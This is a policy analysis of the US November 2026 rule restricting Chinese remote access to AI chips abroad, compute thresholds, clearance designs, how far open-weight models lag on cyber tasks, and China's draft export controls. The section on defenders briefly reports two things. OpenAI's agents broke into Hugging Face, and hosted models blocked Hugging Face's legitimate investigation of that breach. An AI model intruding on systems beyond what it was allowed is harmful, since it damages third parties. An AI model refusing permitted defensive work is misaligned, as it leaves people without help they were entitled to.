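The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared this to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo would have had none. Dozens of other countries, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have had a national cap measured in total processing performance (TPP).

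The caps had exceptions. Any one buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The White House equated this amount with about 1,700 advanced chips. Data centre operators could also apply for approval, so the government would have vetted operators as well as countries. An American operator needed only one approval to build around the world, provided it kept at least three quarters of its controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries. A company from a capped country could seek a narrower approval. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that this could give the company more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its entire country.

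BIS also controlled exports of model weights, because a country that couldn't import enough chips might import a finished model instead. BIS intended to refuse most applications to send weights anywhere except the eighteen partners, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of this, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether rationing by country would have worked. BIS left the text in its regulations for another eighteen months, until it formally repealed and replaced the rule in November 2026. Some of the text restated older guidance, so companies couldn't be sure which parts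 still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What the November rule requires

BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppose an American company wants to sell AI servers to a data centre in Norway that rents computing power to a Chinese video company and other customers. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of access to companies that are headquartered in the listed countries or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

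The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located", so it doesn't matter that Norway is a friendly country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries. This rule doesn't stop the video company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips haven't been exported.

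Under US export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. To show it lacks this knowledge, the seller must obtain records of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS wants ownership checked so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by reorganising or spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre won't provide the records, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping, or the law presumes that it knew.

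The Norwegian operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work between two sites. BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if they are linked only digitally. It is less clear whether BIS also adds different customers together. According to WilmerHale, the count covers the access that companies from the listed countries receive at a site or across linked sites. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 Nvidia H100 chips each would together exceed the threshold. Katten advises data centres to track the total for each customer group, which would matter if BIS counts customers separately.

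According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation of the rule also covers indirect access, such as when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a Chinese company or merely provides models to one. A chip seller might therefore need a licence if a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 of the seller's chips in Norway and sells a model to a bank in Shanghai. The seller would have to know who buys from its customers' customers, which would be difficult for a server maker.

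If the data centre had no Chinese customers when the servers arrived but takes on a large one two years later, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips by then, even if that company had no part in importing them. Katten notes that a seller that ships without a licence has to warn the buyer about this requirement in writing.

Data centres already renting out this much computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says it will decide case by case. It normally refuses to license direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, except for some less powerful chips, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of renting a chip than of buying it. But Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't said what factors it will consider, or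 what happens to a data centre that applies and gets no answer in time.

BIS also says that an older restriction still applies. In its reading, the 2023 words "for an entity" already covered a data centre where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the total computing power remotely. The older restriction depends on the company's share of a data centre, while the new one depends on an absolute amount, so they catch different arrangements. These invented examples assume that every chip is an H100:

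| Chips in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | More than half of the total? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 250 | Yes | No, about 4.0 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes, about 15.8 million |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No, about 11.1 million |

On BIS's reading, the supplier needs a licence in the first two cases but not in the last, even though the Chinese company in the last case has almost three times as much computing power as the one in the first.

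### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s to cross the 12 million threshold. National Law Review gives the same figure and calculates that this takes 95 servers of eight chips each. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 of its B300s, to cross the threshold.

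A data centre with 758 H100s can't train a frontier model in any useful time. An H100 has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 758 of them would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

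They could still train a good model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for China, with the same arithmetic speed in AI work but slower connections between chips. On 758 chips, that run would take about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run, so a company starting from nothing would need longer. Better algorithms since then have presumably shortened the time.

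Running a finished model takes less computing power per user, and 95 servers can serve many people. DeepSeek wrote in early 2025 that its whole online service, then one of the most popular in the world, used about 227 eight-chip servers on average. A customer at the threshold would have about two fifths as many.

The threshold is low if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only wants to prevent frontier training, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low". It makes more sense if BIS also wants to limit how widely Chinese companies can run their models abroad. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions both training and running advanced models. A low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to build up computing power through small rentals from several unconnected data centres.

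The threshold still has a weakness, because TPP measures speed and not the total amount of computing. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for two years stays below the threshold, yet it gets hundreds of times as much computing done as one that exceeds the threshold by renting 1,000 for a weekend.

### Five risky destinations and one favoured one

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips be diverted to China. According to Legal 500, this brings to about 45 the number of countries where every shipment requires a licence by default. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how much it helps American investigators. The commerce secretary can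 add more countries. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export system.

American companies get an exemption from this part if their suppliers report each shipment to BIS monthly. An American cloud company can therefore fill its data centre in Malaysia with chips without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. But if the American company then rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence. WilmerHale found no exception to the data centre control for American operators.

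Under the Diffusion Rule, the UAE would have faced a cap, but in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved it into a group of trusted partners. It was the first Arab country to join, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that the move would let the Emirati government get many sensitive technologies, including AI chips, without a licence.

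The November rule still requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE, but BIS will normally grant one. Shipments don't need a licence when the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organisations. This looks like a small remnant of the Diffusion Rule's system of approved operators. Even these organisations must comply with the data centre control, so an approved Emirati company can't rent unlimited computing power to a Chinese one.

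In effect, the US has replaced three tiers of countries with individual arrangements. A government that wants better terms now has a reason to negotiate its own deal, as the UAE evidently did. It's unclear why Singapore is on the risky list and the UAE on the trusted one, since both host data centres that Chinese companies would like to use. BIS may have confidential evidence about smuggling, or the difference may result from diplomacy.

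### Whether BIS has the power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology, as well as their transfer within a foreign country. The act contains much less about services, and BIS's advisory opinions had left rented computing power outside its rules.

The new rule partly avoids the problem by requiring a licence for the hardware rather than the service. A seller that ships servers to Norway is clearly exporting them, and the government has long been able to ask how an exported product will be used. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) interprets the rule as narrowing the old position without abandoning it.

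BIS has a weaker legal case when no chip moves. If the Norwegian data centre takes on a Chinese customer two years after delivery, BIS says a transfer has occurred. Its regulations support this by defining a transfer within a country as a change in an item's use or user. But in practice BIS is now using the licence to control whether a Norwegian company may sell a service to a Chinese one. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming more authority than the 2018 act has so far been understood to give it.

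The 90-day deadline is harder still to justify. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 hasn't received new chips or changed how its existing ones are used, so it isn't obvious what it would need a licence for. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would waive. The stated consequence of not getting a licence, that the operator will "face future export restrictions", is also oddly mild. BIS's main leverage over these companies is probably that they will want more American chips.

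BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips and other technology through cloud services. The bill won some support from both parties but hadn't become law when BIS issued the rule. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A court might take BIS's support for the bill as an admission that it didn't already have this power. BIS could answer that it only wanted Congress to remove any doubt, as agencies often do.

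BIS's most contentious claim is that the 2023 restriction "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to Chinese companies. It invites anyone who broke the restriction to disclose the violation, though some of the affected businesses had relied on BIS's own published opinions. National Law Review treats BIS's position as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims contestable. Wiley Rein says that, until now, export controls didn't stop data centres from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries.

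These firms have a reason to take that view because they advise companies that might face penalties, but the criticism is fair for at least part of BIS's claim. If a Chinese company paid for the chips and had someone install them in Malaysia, it's natural to say that the seller supplied them "for" that company. It's much less natural to say so if a Malaysian operator bought the chips for general use and a Chinese customer later took up 51% of them, and nothing in the phrase "for an entity" suggests a 50% test.

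A court challenge would face procedural obstacles. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers. BIS also relied on the act to issue the rule without asking for comments first, and is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Chip sellers and data centres that depend on BIS for licences may prefer to object in comments rather than sue.

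BIS acknowledged in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule originated in the Treasury and the National Security Council, which adds to the uncertainty. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, the officials deciding each application may not have wanted the restriction, and they could grant licences generously.

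### Headquarters are a poor measure of danger

The November rule is the closest any government is known to have come to requiring clearance to use large amounts of computing power, but it doesn't require data centre operators to ask who will direct the work, what the model is for or whether the customer can keep the weights secure.

This rule would give no one a reason to stop a Swiss company with no Chinese owners from renting 50,000 chips in Norway to train a model that designs pathogens, and BIS would never review the case. If a Chinese hospital group wanted 800 chips to study medical scans, its supplier would need a licence, which BIS could grant because it decides case by case.

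The only exemption based on purpose is from the data centre control. It covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or posts on a social network, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS considers these systems less dangerous. The exemption excludes anything that generates new content, so a shop that adds a chatbot to the same system would lose it. Katten notes that BIS contradicts the exemption at one point in its explanation of the rule, where it writes that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

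The exemption also shows how difficult it is to check a purpose. A customer can use the same chips to rank videos and, later that day, to train a language model. Unless the data centre monitors how the chips are used, it may have only the customer's word. A January 2026 BIS rule on H200-class chips for China has a similar problem. It made licences depend on buyers checking their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, so BIS has to trust those checks.

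### Earlier plans for checking cloud customers

The US government has considered broader checks before. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers to hide their location. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule combining the two requirements, but it isn't known to have issued a final version.

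Under the proposal, providers and their foreign resellers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address and payment details, and identified the real owners of companies. They would have certified their procedures to the department every year. The department could also have banned or restricted accounts for particular foreigners, or for whole countries where many abuses originated. The proposal would have covered the American data centres that the November 2026 rule leaves out, but only for foreign customers.

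Egan and Heim's 2023 plan focused more directly on frontier AI. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above a threshold of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government, which would adjust the threshold as technology changed. They saw an advantage in controlling rented chips because a provider can limit how many a customer uses and cut off access at any time, which a government can't do after allowing chips to be sold.

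| | November 2026 rule | January 2024 proposal | A full compute clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use is restricted | Companies based in, or owned from, the listed countries | Foreign customers | Anyone above a threshold, at home or abroad |
| Which data centres | Those outside the United States | Those of American providers and their foreign resellers | Both, including developers' own |
| What someone checks | Headquarters, ownership and control | Identity and ownership, with reports on some AI training | Also purpose, security and the people in charge |
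| Who decides | BIS | The provider, unless the Commerce Department imposes a ban | A public agency |

### Designing a clearance

An American biotechnology company might want to rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia for 60 days to train a model of how proteins behave. At 40% of peak speed, the training run would use about 10^25 operations. Today the cloud provider mainly has to check that the company can pay. Under a full clearance, an agency would have to decide whether this company may do this work, and each part of that decision is difficult.

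Vetting would need a threshold that doesn't catch everyone. Applied inside the United States, 12 million TPP would cover many universities and start-ups. Biden's 2023 order used a much higher figure for American data centres, requiring owners to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The biotechnology company would fall far below that. A threshold based on total operations would fit training better than one based on speed, but a provider can't know the total in advance, and a customer can spread a project over several providers, so somebody would have to keep a central register and add up the rentals. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data would catch this company, but the provider would have to know what kind of data the customer was using.

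The agency would also have to choose whether to clear companies or individual projects. Clearing a company once takes little work, but the company can then train anything. Clearing each project tells the agency more, but researchers change their plans constantly and can't wait months for permission each time. A workable compromise might be for the agency to clear the company for a year or two, require it to register each large training run, and do personal checks only on the few people who control the run and the weights. With three or four such people at each company, security clearance delays would be less of an obstacle than they are when a lab's whole staff needs clearance.

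Trustworthiness is the hardest thing for a company to prove. A company can document its ownership fairly easily, and inspectors can test whether it protects its weights, but good intentions are harder to verify and don't guarantee a safe model. The biotechnology company may honestly want to develop medicines and still produce a model that helps someone design a toxin. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose to approve. The agency would therefore learn more by asking how the company will test the finished model, who will get to use it and what would make the company stop. It could check afterwards whether the company did what it said.

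Providers could help check that the work matches the application. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that providers can usually distinguish large-scale training from ordinary use of a finished model, and measure how much computing power it takes, without reading the customer's data. To tell a protein model from a poetry model, however, they would have to look at confidential code and data. Customers would resist that, especially since some of the largest providers build competing AI models. Because a provider such as Google shouldn't decide whether its rivals may train models, providers could report the size and type of each job to the agency and leave the decision there.

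Checks on cloud customers would not be enough. The largest developers increasingly use data centres that they own or that someone has built for them alone, so there may be no independent provider to check them. A clearance scheme that covered only rented computing power would vet small companies and miss the ones most likely to build something dangerous, so the duty would have to fall on whoever runs the chips.

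A clearance must also expire, and someone must be able to withdraw it early. If the agency learned halfway through the 60 days that a hostile government had bought the biotechnology company, the provider could stop the job within minutes. Stopping it on a mistaken suspicion could ruin the company, so the company would need a quick appeal and perhaps the right to save its work under seal in the meantime. The agency would also need fixed deadlines so that it couldn't block a project by delaying.

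A government could start some of this vetting without a permit system. It could keep a register of very large training runs that lists the company, the amount of computing power and a contact who can answer questions. This would cost little and would show the government how many applicants a clearance scheme might have. The old reporting duty for American developers would have provided part of that information, but Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. The US now requires the operator of a Norwegian data centre to find out who owns its customers, but has no comparable requirement for the operator of a data centre in Virginia.

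## Whether restrictions can hold when models spread

Vetting customers who rent large amounts of compute works only while making a dangerous model takes a lot of compute and nobody can download one that is already trained. Herd doubted that states could stop software at the border, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to roughly estimate the size of the problem.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

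In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett, who also co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, presented the paper at a workshop of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. He describes a system of restraint, works out what it depends on and lists the developments that would break it, but doesn't measure or forecast anything.

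Under that system, states ban training runs above a compute threshold, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They also restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and each state lets the others check that it is complying. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

Barnett finds fifteen developments that could defeat this, and judges how hard each would be to undo:

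| What fails | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Tampering with the monitoring |
| Compute thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Keeping dangerous models from existing or spreading | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself | | |
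| Political will | | Dependence on AI; a more divided world or a war | Company lobbying; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible because governments can change their position on inspections but can't erase knowledge of a better training method once it has spread.

Hardware is still fairly easy to find, because most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres. But inspectors could account for 95% of all chips and still fail if the other 5% were enough to train a dangerous model.

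Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The 758 H100 chips at the November rule's threshold would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. If algorithms improve threefold each year, in two years the same chips could produce an equally good model in about 14 months. If they improve sixtyfold, the chips could do it in about nine weeks after just one year of progress. These estimates are too far apart to predict when a compute threshold will stop working.

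A dangerous model is harder to restrict after it has been trained. A developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but someone else can run it on a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and developers make many copies during training. Barnett says there is no known way to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. He therefore wants governments to intervene before training, whereas the US orders of June 2026 restricted finished models.

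He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. That argument applies equally in any year, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. Some of his proposals look cheap, such as making developers report their stocks of chips. Others fit poorly with current policy. For example, he would rather small buyers rent chips from large cloud companies than own them, because rented chips stay where inspectors can find them, but the November rule makes renting harder for Chinese customers.

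Barnett's test, a lasting limit that rival states can verify, is demanding. A government that only wants to keep foreigners some months behind needs much less. For that goal, the important measure is how quickly open-weight models catch up.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, an open model Moonshot AI released in April, was wide enough to put it level with either GPT-5, released the previous August, or GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

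In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber abilities. AISI put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

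The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a model has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours in total. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less because it rests on only a few simulations, and the simulated networks had no defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

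Other estimates are close to these. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Lyptus Research had found a lag of about 5.7 months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is at the long end of AISI's range, but Epoch used a different index, so the result doesn't show that the lag has grown. RUSI describes such figures as widely cited but not well proven, and notes that results also depend on the tools around a model and the skill of its operator.

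A lag in months can also hide a large gap in ability. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51 on another general index, on which Fable 5 had just scored 60. The lag measures how long open developers took to match models they have already caught, so it can't be used to predict when they will catch one that has jumped ahead. AISI warns that its own figures don't predict when open models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

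### Two weeks, six months, two years

If a government restricts a closed model on the day of its release and open-weight developers match it four or seven months later, the restriction can keep that level of ability from outsiders only until then.

| Length of the restriction | Time it has an effect if open models are four months behind | Time it has an effect if they are seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
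| Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Six months | Four months | Six months |
| Two years | Four months | Seven months |

The controls on Fable 5 held for all 18 days they were in force, but a restriction that short denies people very little. Foreign users could still use Anthropic's older models, and GLM-5.2, released the same month, roughly matched February's best closed models on AISI's shorter tasks.

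A six-month restriction falls within the range of the estimates, so it might hold to the end or lose its purpose after four months. A two-year restriction on one model would have no effect on determined outsiders for at least the last 17 of its 24 months. It would still cost the developer its foreign sales and inconvenience customers who obey the rules. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, people could run an equivalent of the restricted model at home by the second year.

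If the government instead restricts whichever models are best at the time, outsiders stay four to seven months behind for the whole two years, because the restricted models keep improving. Like controls on compute, this suits a state that wants to stay ahead of a rival better than one facing a danger from a particular ability, because each ability still reaches everyone after that delay and stays available.

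A restriction might also change the lag. Open developers may learn partly by copying the answers of closed models, so cutting off their access could slow them down, but it could also bring them more customers. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity & Tech* section published the argument that American attempts to deny China technology pushed it to build cheap open models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

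Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. The order to Anthropic came only on 12 June, so it can't account for most of that fall, and price probably matters more. But the order gave users another reason to consider other models. One company founder told Dawn that depending on a single frontier model makes a product less reliable, and another said the episode made open models look like an alternative.

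### Smuggled chips and copied models

Barnett is particularly concerned about smuggling, because smuggled chips leave no sales records for inspectors to follow, but he doesn't estimate how many chips are smuggled. The best-known estimate is from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

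The middle estimate for a year of smuggling is 140,000 chips. If these were all H100s in one data centre, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. The low estimate of 10,000 chips would need almost ten months. The estimate is old, and few of the chips are likely to be in one place because smugglers presumably sell to many buyers. Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. By May 2026, nearly 880,000 chips had been approved for Chinese buyers, more than six times the middle smuggling estimate, though none had shipped.

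Theft of weights is harder to count, because the victim still has the original and may never notice the copy. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has stolen the weights of a current frontier model. The Harris brothers claim that Chinese spies have penetrated every American frontier laboratory, which would make theft likely, but outsiders can't check the claim. There is better evidence for leaks. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later.

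Copying a model by training on its answers leaves more of a record than stealing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The count is Anthropic's own, and it supports the company's case for tighter controls. Copies made this way are usually worse than the original, but the case suggests that a rival can get some of the benefit of theft without obtaining the weights.

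By AISI's figures, someone who steals a frontier model gets its cyber abilities four to seven months before a model with the same abilities would be free to download. The thief gains most just after a big jump in ability, when governments also most want to restrict access.

### What a few months are worth

The best argument for temporary restrictions is that they give defenders time. AISI calls the lag a preparation period, in which people with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards.

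The value of delaying a model's spread depends on how fast defenders repair the flaws it can find. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use. If defenders with early access repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month, 410 are left after four months and 210 after seven. If they repair only 2% a month, 922 are left after four months and 868 after seven. Slow defenders gain little from the extra three months, and a government would do better to help them work faster.

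Defenders also need access to the model while attackers don't have it. The order of 12 June prevented this for two weeks because it cut off defenders too. The exemption for trusted partners on 26 June came much closer to meeting this need.

A security fix protects users only after they install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to attackers. Developers of the Firefox web browser publish the code for security fixes before sending users the updates. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies may therefore help attackers if they use the preparation period to find flaws faster than they can deliver updates.

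Open weights help some defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but they blocked the work. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that such defences can stop millions of attacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

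Another argument for restrictions is that large-scale use takes a lot of compute even when the weights are free. This is weak protection against ordinary crime. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Ten thousand runs would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 or $12,000 with V4-Pro, and a criminal group could afford either. For now, the models' limited ability is a separate obstacle, since on average neither finished the attack.

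The argument is much stronger for states. A government that wants AI throughout its economy and army, or thousands of copies doing research day and night, needs large data centres. More compute can also make a single model more capable. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (small pieces of text) per task, it could handle cyber tasks that take humans 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours with two million tokens. Barnett accepts that if dangerous uses need this much compute, they may be feasible only in large clusters that governments already monitor. Chip controls can therefore still limit a rival state after it has downloaded the best open model, though they won't stop a small group that needs only one copy.

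### Who can stop the next release

Every open-weight model that AISI or Epoch identified as leading in 2026 came from a Chinese company. The United States can ban Americans from using these models, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report in July that the White House preferred to ban particular models rather than all of them. Such a ban would not affect copies abroad, and it would be hard to define, since an American start-up might have modified the model or a European company might host a version of it. Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

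China can restrict a model before its weights are published, and on 16 October 2026 it proposed rules for doing so. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft covers large models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) or rank among the world's top ten. The new controls would not apply to access through an API or a website. The draft's compute threshold is the same as that of the control on weights that Washington dropped a month later.

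The compute threshold alone would catch few of China's open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a seventeenth of the threshold amount. The size limit would matter more, since Kimi K3 is big enough to qualify, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

China's draft AI export controls would exempt technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Companies could then export that work once they had registered it, so the draft isn't a ban on open weights. The registration requirement took effect immediately, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets it as a way for officials to gather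 data before they decide what to license. The rest was still a draft on 17 November, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

If China adopts the draft, officials could later refuse a licence for a model that worried them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if people consider Mythos-level models risky, China won't want them to be open either. Users abroad would then depend on open models from developers outside China, which have sometimes trailed Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch's index in August 2025, five points below an open model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. A refusal would probably lengthen the lag and keep American restrictions effective for longer, though models already published would remain available.

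Mythos Preview offers an early test of whether open models' lag is growing. If open developers still need four to seven months to catch up, one of them should match its April 2026 cyber abilities between August and November. A delay of a year or more would mean that a six-month restriction could reliably end before an open substitute appeared. If the lag instead shrank to a few weeks, even trusted partners with early access would have little time to fix security flaws.

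## How Europe, Britain and other states have responded

Most governments can't withdraw a frontier model or stop a developer from publishing its weights, because no frontier developer is based in their country. They have still written rules for AI, backed their own models and bargained over chips. If states other than the US and China matter, some of these efforts should have affected what the US or China did.

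### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on these governments' rules. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has some influence over how AI is used or regulated but hosts no frontier developer. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but with too little compute to count as frontier developers. The paper covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

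The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search of a country's official sources found nothing in an area, they recorded that too. An AI model proposed most of the entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each country.

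Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 (22%) are binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions, Brazil 18 and Britain 12. About half of the jurisdictions have no binding rule of their own. South Africa has no relevant provisions because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

Most of the binding rules don't apply to the companies that build the models. Britain's binding rules are all in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil's rules cover courts, elections and crimes. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues also say in their summary that none legally requires developers to test their models, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South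 Korea's AI law as such a requirement. The detailed findings are probably right, because they identify the provision.

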